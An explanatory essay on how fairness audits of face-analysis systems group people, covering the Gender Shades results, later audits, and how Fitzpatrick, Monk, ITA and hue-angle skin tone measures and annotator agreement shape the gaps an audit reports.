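# How the categories used in a fairness audit change the bias it finds

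## How a fairness audit sorts people into groups

A fairness audit is a test of whether an AI system works equally well for different groups of people. The auditor runs the system on a set of cases, sorts the people in those cases into groups, and computes an error rate for each group instead of one average for everybody. Researchers call this disaggregated evaluation. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, give a small invented example of why the average is not enough. A test set holds 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, and the system gets every A right and every B wrong. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which sounds respectable, and it fails every single member of group B. (Barocas and colleagues themselves avoid the word "audit" for such tests, because in other industries an audit is an official examination with agreed roles, and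 it covers procedures and documents too. The looser use has stuck anyway.)

Researchers have run tests like this on speech recognition, software that selects patients for extra care, and systems that name household objects. The best-known case comes from face analysis.

### The five steps of an audit

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese computer vision company Face++ for their paper *Gender Shades* (2018). These programs label a photographed face "male" or "female". Existing collections of test faces consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so the researchers built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Their audit followed five steps common to nearly all audits of this kind: choosing an attribute, choosing an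 instrument, assigning labels, forming groups, and comparing error rates.

The attribute is the property of people, such as age, by which the auditor suspects performance differs. Buolamwini and Gebru chose two, gender and skin type. An attribute is usually a construct, something one wants to measure but does not observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, took this vocabulary from the social sciences, where a standard example is socioeconomic status. A researcher has to infer it from income, education or occupation, and every such inference rests on assumptions. Even measuring height requires deciding whether to include shoes or hair, and whether standing height is the right quantity for someone who uses a wheelchair.

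An instrument is the procedure that turns a person, an image or a model's output into a category or a number. For skin, Buolamwini and Gebru used the Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale from dermatology based on how skin burns and tans in the sun. They liked its scientific origins but noted that it is skewed towards light skin, since three of its six types can apply to people whom others perceive as White.

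Then somebody has to apply the instrument. Three annotators, including both authors, labelled the portraits, and a board-certified surgical dermatologist supplied the definitive skin types. They all worked from photographs. The gender labels came from names, titles and appearance. At this step the auditor has to worry about reliability, which is how closely repeated measurements, or different raters, agree. Jacobs and Wallach write the $n$-th measurement of a person's height as

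$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where $h$ is the true height and $\epsilon_n$ is the error. If the errors are small and scatter evenly around zero, the measurements agree closely and their average closes in on $h$. Agreement alone guarantees nothing, though: a ruler with its first two centimetres sawn off gives the same wrong answer every time. Errors can also differ between groups. On dating websites, men overstate their height more often than women do, and by more, so anyone who took those heights at face value would get the difference between the sexes wrong.

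To form groups, an audit has to decide which labels to combine. Buolamwini and Gebru merged skin types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker", which gave them 681 lighter and 589 darker people. They used two bins because a rater working from a photograph can easily be one type off, and most such errors leave the person in the correct bin, though confusing III with IV does not. They had also picked countries whose majority populations lie at opposite ends of the scale, to keep the bins distinct. They then split each bin by gender, which produced four groups.

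The last step is arithmetic. The error rate of a group is the share of its faces that the classifier got wrong, and the gap is the difference in error rate between groups, usually between the worst-served and the best-served. Buolamwini and Gebru obtained these figures:

| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
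| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 20.8 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% | 33.8 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 34.4 |

The paper's abstract reports error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and a maximum of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. People often quote these numbers as a pair, but the first is for IBM's product and the second is for Face++'s. The largest gap within a single system is 34.4 points, for IBM's. The paper labels the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, but the group figures average to the overall error when weighted by group size, as plain misclassification rates should.

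Image quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose 437 portraits had the most consistent pose and lighting. These portraits showed 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned people. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and made no other errors.

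### What later audits found

All three companies had responded with new versions by August 2018, and the gap on the same portraits had fallen to 1.5 points for Microsoft, 3.6 for Face++ and 16.7 for IBM. Amazon's classifier, which the original audit did not cover, had a gap of 31.4 points at the time. IBM has since stopped making face recognition and analysis software, and Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Amazon and a smaller vendor, Clarifai, still offered gender classification when *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) surveyed the market.

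It is less clear how far the repairs extended. *Saving Face* (2020), which used celebrity photographs, found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps on gender classification, a task on which outsiders had publicly tested both companies. The paper suggests that public audits may push companies to fix the audited task and little else.

Gaps also reappeared when audits used new faces. In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024) tested products from Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ on photographs of 6,579 professional cricketers, sorted by region. Accuracy on men was above 98% everywhere. Accuracy on women was lower for the "Global South" than for the "Global North": 82.1% versus 95.4% for Amazon, 88.4% versus 96.3% for Microsoft, and 61.3% versus 89.7% for Face++. Open-source classifiers vary even more. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports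 that, on computer-generated faces sorted by race, InsightFace and DeepFace did worst on Black women, with accuracies between 32.5% and 58.5% depending on the image generator. On the same task, FairFace was at least 95.5% accurate for women of every racial category.

Audits of other face tasks also find gaps, though some are small. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tests whether software can find a face in a deliberately degraded picture. It uses the same split between types I to III and IV to VI, which it calls customary, and reports an error of 8.5% for lighter people and 9.7% for darker people. For face recognition, where software decides whether two photographs show the same person, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes ongoing test results. Its *FRTE Demographics* breaks them down by region of birth, age and sex, but includes no measure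 of skin. Face recognition mistakes can lead to wrongful arrests, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the United States as of March 2026.

The direction of the gap is fairly consistent across the gender classifiers. Where the gap is large, the classifiers tend to be least accurate for women with darker skin, Black women, or women from the Global South. The sizes of the gaps are much harder to compare because these are three different groups. For example, 346 of the 589 darker-skinned people in *Gender Shades* came from South Africa, but Jaiswal and colleagues put South African cricketers in the Global North, a region they chose partly because most of its players have lighter skin.

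### Why auditors turned from race to skin tone

Buolamwini and Gebru considered labelling faces by race but chose skin type instead. People who identify as Black in the United States have skin of many shades, so a test set of lighter-skinned Black people would reveal little about how a system handles darker-skinned ones. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time within them. Skin type seemed more precise, and it had a plausible link to the failure they were looking for, since camera makers calibrate default settings for light skin and a badly exposed face is hard to analyse.

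*Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) argues that a vision model receives only the appearance of a face, which leaves out the social history that makes up much of race. If the people in the pictures have not stated their race, an annotator has to guess it, and the guess depends on the annotator's own idea of where the racial boundaries are.

Auditors also have a more practical reason to use skin tone. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, point out that privacy law protects race and ethnicity data and that image collections often lack them, so skin tone can serve as a proxy. Auditors who use it this way still want to know about race, while those who drop race because it is the wrong variable for a vision model want to measure what the camera recorded, even though both will write "skin tone" in the report.

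### Three meanings of skin tone

The phrase can mean constitutive pigmentation, the skin's own colour without the effects of lighting and camera. Melanin, haemoglobin and carotene produce this colour, and a spectrophotometer can measure it from the light the skin reflects. Dermatologists are concerned with this meaning.

Skin tone can also mean apparent colour, the colour in the image. Thong and colleagues argue that fairness tests of vision models should use apparent colour because that is what the model receives. Computer-generated faces have only apparent colour, and in photographs it can differ greatly from pigmentation. *TrueSkin* (2025) describes a backlit face that looks dark, although the contrast between its lit and unlit parts indicates brown skin, and a tan face that looks light because of strong reflections. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) found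 that existing skin tone classifiers often fail to separate skin from imaging conditions and do no better than chance.

Skin tone is also a social category, based on how other people see and treat someone. Barrett and colleagues stress that it keeps this social meaning when audits use it instead of race. The sociologist Ellis Monk, who helped design the ten-step Monk Skin Tone scale, has traced attitudes toward lighter and darker skin in the United States from slavery to the present.

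A person photographed in sunshine and again in deep shade has the same pigmentation in both pictures, and probably the same social category, but a different apparent colour. If a classifier fails only on the shaded picture, an auditor who sorts by apparent colour will report a problem with dark images, while one who sorts by pigmentation may see hardly any pattern. These categories can overlap in practice. NIST notes that underexposed photographs of dark-skinned people raise the rate at which software misses a true match, so a fault of exposure affects people with a certain pigmentation. *Gender Shades* mixes all three categories. It uses a scale for how skin responds to sun, relies on raters who judged by the colour in a portrait, and addresses discrimination, which depends on social category.

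*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) tested whether skin colour itself explains the gap in accuracy. The team, working at IBM Research, rebuilt a close copy of the parliamentary test set and digitally lightened the skin in portraits of 212 darker-skinned women, leaving everything else unchanged. Depending on the recolouring method, IBM's classifier went from a wrong label to a right one for only 5 or 9 of the women. The team concluded that skin type does not drive the gap and pointed instead to the structure of lips, eyes and cheeks, and to makeup. IBM had an interest in the answer, and the test covered only its own product. But Buolamwini and Gebru had already suggested that darker skin may go along with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were scarce in the training data. The gap is real under either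 explanation, but grouping people by skin type shows only who is misclassified more often, not why.

The labels an auditor uses to sort people can also change the gap an audit finds, even when the model and images stay the same. When the predictions in *Gender Shades* are sorted by skin type alone, the gap is 12.2 points for Microsoft, 11.8 for Face++ and 19.2 for IBM, so Face++ has the smallest gap. When the same predictions are sorted by gender alone, the gaps are 8.1, 20.6 and 14.7 points, and Face++ has the largest. Changing how a single attribute is measured may also be enough to change the result. In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) used two different colour measures to sort the faces given to one expression-reading model, and concluded that the more widely used measure may overlook disparities that affect darker-skinned people.

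## What the Fitzpatrick, Monk and colorimetric measures record

Auditors of vision models mostly label skin in one of three ways. Fitzpatrick types are supposed to come from questions about sunburn. Monk tones come from matching skin to a colour swatch by eye, and colorimetric values come from a meter or from the pixels of an image. Audit reports call all of these "skin tone", so it helps to know how each label is produced.

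### Fitzpatrick skin type

Thomas Fitzpatrick, a dermatologist at Harvard Medical School, devised his scale in 1975 to set doses for a new psoriasis treatment. Patients swallow a drug that makes skin more sensitive to light and then go under ultraviolet lamps, and too much light causes a bad burn. At first doctors used hair and eye colour to judge how much light a white patient could tolerate, and some early doses were too high. (*Skin Tone and Medical Devices*, Monk's slide deck for the US Food and Drug Administration, reproduces Fitzpatrick's 1988 account of this.) Fitzpatrick therefore asked patients how their skin reacted to the sun instead of judging by their appearance.

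*Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* (Del Bino, Duval and Bernerd, 2018) describes how people answer the Fitzpatrick questionnaire. They recall their first unprotected sun exposure of the early summer and grade how much their skin had burned after 24 hours and how well it had tanned after seven days. The original scale had four types, I to IV, all for white skin. Dermatologists later added type V for brown skin of Asian and Latin American origin and type VI for dark skin of African origin.

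With the additions, the Fitzpatrick scale classifies white people by how their skin burns and tans, but brown and black people largely by skin colour or ethnic origin, which the original questions did not cover.

Over the years the scale also became a colour chart. The five skin colours on emoji keyboards, for example, are Fitzpatrick types with I and II merged. Monk's slides include a typical chart, which pairs each sun reaction with some colour words:

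| Type | Reaction to sun | Colour words |
|---|---|---|
| I | Always burns, never tans | Light, pale white |
| II | Usually burns, tans with difficulty | White, fair |
| III | Burns mildly, tans gradually | Medium, white to olive |
| IV | Rarely burns, tans with ease | Olive, moderate brown |
| V | Very rarely burns, tans very easily | Brown, dark brown |
| VI | Never burns, tans very easily | Black, very dark brown |

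The Fitzpatrick chart describes each skin type by its colour and its reaction to sun, and the two descriptions can conflict. Someone with olive skin who burns easily is type II by reaction and type IV by colour, and the chart has no rule for choosing between them.

Computer vision researchers have generally assigned Fitzpatrick types by colour alone, although the scale exists because appearance turned out to be a poor guide to how skin reacts to sun. Monk's deck reproduces slides from October 2020 by John Howard and colleagues at a US government-backed test facility in Maryland. They pointed out that all the vision research using Fitzpatrick types relied on people judging pigmentation in images, as the annotators for *Gender Shades* had done, and thought such ratings probably do not reflect Fitzpatrick type.

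Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, had about 1,750 volunteers report their own Fitzpatrick type, as Fitzpatrick intended, and measured the colour of their hands with a meter. Each step up the Fitzpatrick scale corresponded to 14.7 units of lightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), but the volunteers' skin only ranged from about 30 to 70. A statistical model that combined measured colour with race explained 30% of the variation in Fitzpatrick answers. A similar model that also included the test site and the background behind the swatches explained 57% of the variation in Monk ratings.

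So most of the variation in Fitzpatrick answers comes from something other than skin colour. This is a problem for an auditor who wants to measure colour, but not for a dermatologist choosing a lamp setting, because the scale is meant to record how skin reacts to sun.

### The Monk Skin Tone scale

Harvard Gazette's *Teaching algorithms about skin tones* (2022) traces the Monk scale to 2019, when Ellis Monk and his wife were expecting a baby and wondered what skin tone the child would have. She said a comprehensive scale would be useful and urged him to make one. Around the same time, researchers at Google were looking for an alternative to the Fitzpatrick scale. Google released Monk's scale openly in May 2022 and began using it in image search and photo filters.

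The Monk scale has ten colours, running from nearly white to nearly black. Ten is a compromise between six shades, which had left too many people out, and 40, which Google's *A closer look at the research* describes as almost impossible to use reliably when rating images. Each colour comes as a flat swatch and as a shaded sphere, or "orb", which looks more like skin under a light.

Raters can use the Monk scale in person or on photographs. For in-person rating, Monk's instructions are to print the card on a colour-accurate printer, punch a hole in each patch, and move the card over the skin until one patch matches. Rating a photograph is harder because the lighting has already changed the colour of the skin in the picture. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) wanted annotators to discount the lighting and judge the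 person's skin tone as other people would perceive it. They chose photographers as their experts partly because photographers did this readily, whereas the dermatologists in their pilot tended to estimate the tone of the skin under the clothes.

A Monk label on a photograph is an annotator's judgement of the person's skin tone, made by mentally discounting the lighting, so it can differ from the colour of the pixels even when the annotator makes no mistake.

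#### How the ten colours came about

Monk's slides list three inputs: extensive fieldwork in the United States and Brazil, software that generates faces for psychology experiments, and world maps of ultraviolet exposure and skin tone. They also mention interviews and national surveys that tested the scale, and a US study of older adults that adopted it in 2021. They do not show how the inputs led to these particular ten colours. Cook and colleagues write that the method is "not publicly known", which seems fair of the procedure, though not of the inputs.

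In *Monastic Color Reproduction*, Cheng (2024) examined the colour values that Google publishes for the Monk scale and found that the swatches are unevenly spaced. Lightness falls by about 2 units from the first swatch to the second, rises by about 1 to the third, and drops by 23 between the fifth and the sixth. The lightest swatch, at 94.2, is brighter than ordinary copier paper, and the darkest, at 14.6, is darker than the black tape that optics laboratories use to block light. Cheng could not tell whether the values were based on measurements of real skin.

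Only three of the Monk scale's ten swatches (the sixth, seventh and eighth) fall within the lightness range of 30 to 70 that Cook and colleagues measured on their volunteers. The scale is meant partly for photographs, where skin is often brighter than it is under a meter, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. Google also deliberately chose not to space the colour values evenly, arguing that even spacing would ignore how colourism has affected different communities. That argument supports choosing the shades on social grounds, but it does not explain why the third swatch is lighter than the second.

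The Monk scale's orbs make its categories even less distinct. Cheng looked at 8,000 pixels of the lightest orb and found 1,075 different colours, spread widely enough to match any tone from 1 to 6.

#### Which scale people find inclusive

The main published case for the Monk scale is *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?* (Heldreth, Monk and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,214 people in the United States about three scales: the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, the ten-point Monk scale, and the 40-shade palette of the cosmetics brand Fenty Beauty. Respondents found Fitzpatrick less inclusive than the other two, especially women, people of colour and people with darker skin. The survey showed no statistically meaningful difference between Monk and Fenty in how well people felt represented, although Fenty has four times as many shades.

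Monk was testing his own scale, and most of his co-authors worked at Google, which had adopted it. The result is still believable, given how few categories the Fitzpatrick scale has for darker skin. But "inclusive" in this survey means that people felt the scale represented them, and someone can feel represented by a scale and still pick a swatch far from their measured skin colour.

Which skin tone scale people prefer also depends on the background it is shown against. Cook and colleagues built the Colorimetric Skin Tone scale from 2,517 meter readings of faces, with ten swatches evenly spaced in lightness from 20 to 70. They asked their volunteers whether it or the Monk scale better matched their own skin. Against a grey background, every racial group preferred the new scale. Against white, Black volunteers still preferred it, but Asian, Hispanic and White volunteers preferred Monk. This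 team, too, found in favour of its own scale. Because changing the background reversed some groups' preferences, a preference survey is weak evidence about which scale describes skin better.

### CIELAB and the individual typology angle

Colorimetric measures replace the swatch with numbers. Most of them use CIELAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination introduced in 1976 to follow human colour vision. It describes any colour with three values. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a* value is negative for green and positive for red, and b* is negative for blue and positive for yellow. The difference between two colours is the straight-line distance between them:

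$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}$$

Cook and colleagues measured both sides of each volunteer's face and found an average difference of 3.5 between left and right. By Cheng's figures, Monk's first and second swatches differ by less than that, at 2.7, while his fifth and sixth differ by 23.4.

The values can be measured directly on the skin. The meter in Cook's experiment touches the skin and records a patch of 7 square millimetres under its own white lights, so room lighting does not affect the reading. The reading still depends on where the meter is placed. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026), a study of devices that the English health service lent to Covid patients, reports taking four readings from the back of each patient's hand while avoiding pigmented spots. Readings from elsewhere on the body could have put the same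 patients in other categories, since *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* (2024) found considerable variation between sites on one person.

Software can also take the values from a photograph by finding the skin and averaging its pixels. The rest of the calculation is the same, but the result describes the skin's apparent colour, which also depends on the lighting and the camera.

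To get from three values to one, researchers usually compute the individual typology angle, or ITA:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

On a graph with b* along the bottom and L* up the side, this is the angle of a line drawn from the point where L* is 50 and b* is 0 to the colour in question. Higher angles mean lighter skin. The usual bands are:

| ITA | Band |
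|---|---|
| Above 55° | Very light |
| 41° to 55° | Light |
| 28° to 41° | Intermediate |
| 10° to 28° | Tan |
| −30° to 10° | Brown |
| Below −30° | Dark |

Like the Fitzpatrick scale, the individual typology angle (ITA) scale began with White people and was later extended to darker skin. *A colorimetric comparison of sunless with natural skin tan* (2020) reproduces the original scheme by Chardon and colleagues, which has only five classes. The scheme classed all skin below 10° as "brown", and the skin colours plotted with it came from a large White sample.

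ITA is a good measure of pigmentation when taken with a meter on bare skin. Del Bino and colleagues at the cosmetics company L'Oréal report that it accounted for 87% of the variation in the amount of melanin visible in stained skin samples. ITA is less reliable when calculated from photographs.

#### What dimmer light does to the angle

Take a face in a photograph with L* = 60 and b* = 15:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{60 - 50}{15}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi} = 33.7^\circ$$

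That is "intermediate". Now dim the light so that L* drops to 52 and leave b* alone:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{52 - 50}{15}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi} = 7.6^\circ$$

The same person is now classed as "brown", two bands darker. Many researchers also use 28° to approximate the line between Fitzpatrick types III and IV, as Thong and colleagues describe. By that rule, this person has moved from the lighter half of the audit to the darker half, although their skin has not changed.

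Holding b* fixed is a simplification, because dimmer light lowers it too. In the CIELAB formulas, dimming a scene evenly multiplies L* + 16, a* and b* by the same factor. Here the factor is 68/76, so b* falls to 13.4 and the ITA is 8.5° instead of 7.6°, which is still "brown". Losing about 28% of the light is enough to cause this change. Automatic exposure may compensate, or it may darken the person further if there is a bright window behind them.

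ITA values from real photographs can be much further off. In *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions*, Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2026) computed ITA for patches of healthy skin in clinical photographs of patients whose Fitzpatrick types dermatologists had recorded. A shadowed patch from a type I patient had an ITA of −6.6°, which is classed as "brown". A patch from a type V patient, in bright light or flash, had an ITA of 59.3°, which is classed as "very light".

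#### The fixed 50

Thong and colleagues explain the 50 in the formula as the lightness at which colours reach their greatest intensity, while Cook and colleagues say that it has no theoretical support. Either way, it makes an increase in yellow count as darker for light skin and as lighter for dark skin. At L* = 60, raising b* from 10 to 20 lowers the ITA from 45° to 26.6°, which moves the skin from "light" to "tan". At L* = 40, the same change raises the ITA from −45° to −26.6°, which moves the skin from "dark" to "brown".

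### Hue angle

ITA also has no place for a*, the green-red axis. Chardon and colleagues acknowledged this in their original paper and said that a* should be taken into account to represent other populations better. The hue angle brings it back:

$$h^* = \arctan\left(\frac{b^*}{a^*}\right)$$

Hue angle is measured in degrees, where 0 is pure red and 90 is pure yellow, and skin falls between the two. Thong and colleagues, who introduced the measure to fairness testing, count skin above 55° as yellow and skin below it as red.

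Two people who both have L* = 60 and b* = 15 have the same ITA, 33.7°, so an audit that sorts by ITA cannot separate them. If one has an a* of 8 and the other an a* of 14, their hue angles are 61.9° and 47.0°, so the first counts as yellow and the second as red. The colour difference between them is 6, nearly twice the average difference between the two sides of one face.

Thong and colleagues pair hue with L* rather than ITA. Hue and ITA are both angles calculated from b*, so a change in yellowness would change both, and it would be hard to tell which one had affected a model's output.

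Hue angle has the advantage that uniform dimming doesn't change it, because a* and b* shrink by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. Coloured light does change it. An old-fashioned yellowish bulb, for example, raises b* and makes everyone's skin measure as yellower. Blood flow also affects the hue angle, because a* rises with redness, so a person who has just been running will have a lower hue angle than the same person at rest.

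### Why no exact conversion exists

| Instrument | Original purpose | What somebody does | Output | What the output omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick skin type | Setting ultraviolet doses | Recalls burning and tanning; in vision research, judges a photograph | Type I to VI | Exact colour |
| Monk Skin Tone scale | Covering a wide range of skin tones | Picks the closest of ten colours by eye | Tone 1 to 10 | Sun reaction; hue as a separate value |
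| ITA | Classifying skin by measured colour | Measures L* and b* with a meter or from pixels | Angle, usually in six bands | Redness (a*) |
| Hue angle | Describing where a colour lies between red and yellow | Measures a* and b* with a meter or from pixels | Angle, 0° to 90° for skin | Lightness |

Fitzpatrick types cannot be converted exactly to ITA values, because people of one type span several ITA bands and people of different types share a band. Del Bino and colleagues report that Asian people whom dermatologists classify as type V span five of the six bands on meter readings, from "light" to "dark". People of African origin in France and the United States, classified as type VI, range from "intermediate" to "dark". White people also fall in the intermediate band. Someone with an ITA of 35°, which is in that band, might therefore burn easily or hardly ever, and might be type VI.

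ITA cannot determine a Monk tone either, because many colours have the same ITA. A colour with L* = 60 and b* = 15 has the same ITA as one with L* = 70 and b* = 30. If a* is 10 in both, the closest Monk swatch is the sixth for the first colour and the fifth for the second.

Each Monk swatch has published colour values, so it can be converted to an angle, but that angle describes the swatch and not the skin of the people who choose it. Putting Cheng's table through the ITA formula gives roughly 83°, 80°, 72°, 65°, 50°, 11°, −20°, −55°, −78° and −84°. Four swatches are "very light", three are "dark", and none is "intermediate", so the person in the lighting example, at 33.7°, has to choose a swatch from another band. Cook and colleagues found that volunteers rated themselves 0.7 of a step lighter on the Monk scale when its background was white instead of grey, so any formula for estimating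 skin colour from a chosen swatch would also have to account for the background.

Researchers can estimate Fitzpatrick type from ITA, most commonly by assigning one type to each ITA band. Alipour and colleagues tested this method on 920 skin patches and found that it agreed with the dermatologists' labels 22.9% of the time. Labelling every patch type II would have agreed 51.3% of the time.

The test deliberately included shadows and glare, and it had only 12 patches of type V and 3 of type VI, so it provides little evidence about dark skin. The results for the lighter types are more informative. The average ITA was 49.0° for type I, 44.9° for type II, 42.9° for type III and 43.9° for type IV. These averages differ little, and type IV is slightly lighter than type III. Bad lighting probably accounts for some of this, but the first four Fitzpatrick types were meant to describe how skin reacts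 to the sun, not to rank people by colour, and even perfectly lit photographs would not show that reaction.

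## Self-reports, annotators and colour meters

The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales don't specify who does the rating. People can pick their own category, strangers can pick it for them from a photograph, or a researcher can hold a colour meter to the skin and convert the reading to a category. Published work is often vague about this step. Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described the procedure in detail, analysed how uncertain the labels were, and reported how many people fell into each category. Seven left it unclear who the annotators were.

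The vagueness would do little harm if everyone who applied a scale arrived at the same label, but they often don't.

### People rating themselves

Fitzpatrick wrote his questions for patients to answer about themselves. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) tested how well such answers track skin colour. At the Maryland test facility, 181 Black and 164 White volunteers each chose one of six descriptions of how their skin reacts to the sun. The team also measured the lightness of both cheekbones with a colour meter and averaged the two readings.

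They compared the two using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of volunteers in which the one with the higher Fitzpatrick type also has the darker skin, minus the share in which that person has the lighter skin. Tau was 0.51, so about three pairs in four were in the expected order, ignoring ties. Within each racial group it fell to 0.23, or about six pairs in ten, compared with five by chance.

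Most of the overall association therefore came from the difference between Black volunteers, who most often chose type VI, and White volunteers, who most often chose type III. Race alone explained 72% of the variation in measured lightness, while Fitzpatrick type alone explained 48%, even though it has six categories and race had only two. Including only Black and White people made race a stronger predictor, because the two groups' meter readings barely overlapped. Howard and colleagues conclude about Fitzpatrick type, "Don't use this measure to evaluate computer vision applications."

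### Strangers rating photographs

Most auditors have only photographs, so they rely on annotators. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales and its implications on healthcare*, Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025) photographed 90 surgical patients at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco and cropped patches of the forehead and both cheeks from each face. Three annotators rated every patch three times on each of two scales, Fitzpatrick and Monk, in random order. The patients also rated themselves on printed copies of both scales.

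Each annotator was consistent with himself or herself. The usual index of internal consistency, Cronbach's alpha, was between 0.88 and 0.93. Agreement between annotators was much worse. The study reports it in several ways, including Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between annotators about the same patient, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected after shuffling all the ratings among the patients. Perfect agreement gives 1 and shuffled ratings give about 0. The annotators scored 0.41 on both scales, so they disagreed more than half as much as shuffled ratings would.

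But the same annotators ranked the patients from lightest to darkest in almost the same order. Kendall's W, which measures agreement on rankings alone and also has a maximum of 1, was 0.90 for Fitzpatrick and 0.85 for Monk. Annotators can agree on the order and disagree on every label, for example if one gives three patients types II, III and IV and another gives them III, IV and V. If the auditor then splits the sample between types III and IV, as *Gender Shades* did, the first annotator puts one patient in the darker group and the second puts two.

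Much of the disagreement involved the third annotator. The first two annotators had a weighted kappa (an agreement score that gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.63 on the Fitzpatrick scale, but their scores with the third were only 0.39 and 0.29. The figures for the Monk scale were within 0.03 of these. In this study, agreement depended much more on the annotator than on the scale. However, there were only three annotators, and Cu and colleagues report a very wide margin of error for their main measure of agreement. Its value for the Fitzpatrick scale was 0.66, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.87.

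Annotators' ratings also depended on which patch of skin they judged. They rated the right cheek about 0.4 of a Fitzpatrick type darker than the forehead, and the left cheek about the same as the forehead. People's cheeks do not usually differ that much, so the likely cause is light falling from one side.

#### Do annotators avoid the extremes?

The annotators tended to rate patients who called themselves light as darker, and patients who called themselves dark as lighter. Cu and colleagues suggest that annotators favour the middle of a scale, while patients favour the ends.

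Their most striking figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. They subtracted the patient's own rating from the annotators' rating, then correlated the difference with the patient's own rating, which gave −0.82 for Fitzpatrick and −0.84 for Monk. But the patient's rating is part of both quantities, so the correlation would have been about −0.71 even if the annotators had ignored the photographs and picked numbers at random, with the same spread as the patients' answers.

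A regression in the same paper is more useful. According to the note to the regression table, it models the difference between the two ratings, with a coefficient of −0.73 for Fitzpatrick. If so, when patients rated themselves one type darker, the annotators' rating also got darker, but only by about 0.27 of a type. The corresponding figure for Monk is 0.18 of a step. The result is easy to misread because of the abstract's statement that darker self-reports went with lighter annotator scores, which suggests that annotators reversed the order.

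Annotators who avoid extremes would produce this pattern. So would patients who chose their own category carelessly. These patients had no mirror and sat in hospital rooms with different lighting. Both probably contributed, but without meter readings there is no way to tell how much of the compression came from the annotators.

### Why other studies report better agreement

Other teams report much higher agreement on the same scale. Matias and colleagues, who built a collection of 42,313 face photographs with Monk labels, had one expert label all 3,564 people in it and two more annotators label 1,000 of them. All three followed a ten-page protocol that forbade inferring skin tone from race or lighting. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.935, although they chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time. They were within one tone of each other 88% of the time.

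The protocol and the reference photographs beside each face may well have helped. The choice of people also raised alpha. The check used 100 people from each of the ten Monk tones, and in a sample spread that widely, shuffled ratings differ greatly, which makes $D_e$ large.

This effect can be strong. If two annotators always differ by exactly one Monk tone, and disagreement is measured as the squared difference, then $D_o = 1$. When the ratings are spread evenly over tones 1 to 10, $D_e$ is 16.5 and alpha is 0.94. When the ratings cluster, with a standard deviation of 0.92 tones, $D_e$ is 1.7 and alpha falls to 0.41, even though the annotators are equally good. Most of the veterans in San Francisco had rated themselves towards the lighter end, so part of the gap between 0.41 and 0.935 may reflect who was in the photographs.

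#### Annotators in different countries

Schumann and colleagues also report high agreement, and they looked for differences between countries. They took 1,515 photographs, in good and bad light, of 19 people who together covered the whole Monk scale. They photographed each person within a four-hour period so that nobody's tan could change. Monk himself approved a label for each person, which served as the reference.

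In a first experiment, five professional photographers in India and five in the United States rated one well-lit picture of each person, mixed in with other pictures, and about a week later they rated a badly lit one. The Indian photographers' median rating was within one tone of Monk's label for 89% of the people pictured, and the American photographers' median was within one tone for 83%. The two groups differed significantly on only three images. For one person, the Indian photographers tended to choose tones 3 to 5 and the American photographers 5 to 7.

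The larger experiment used trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, with five ratings per image from each country. Annotators within a country agreed closely. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the people pictured, was between 0.86 and 0.94. But ratings differed systematically between countries. The test statistic for this difference was 1.97, out of a maximum of 4 for five countries, and cannot be converted into a number of tones. The countries also differed significantly, though less, when the annotators labelled 86,809 faces in ordinary web photographs.

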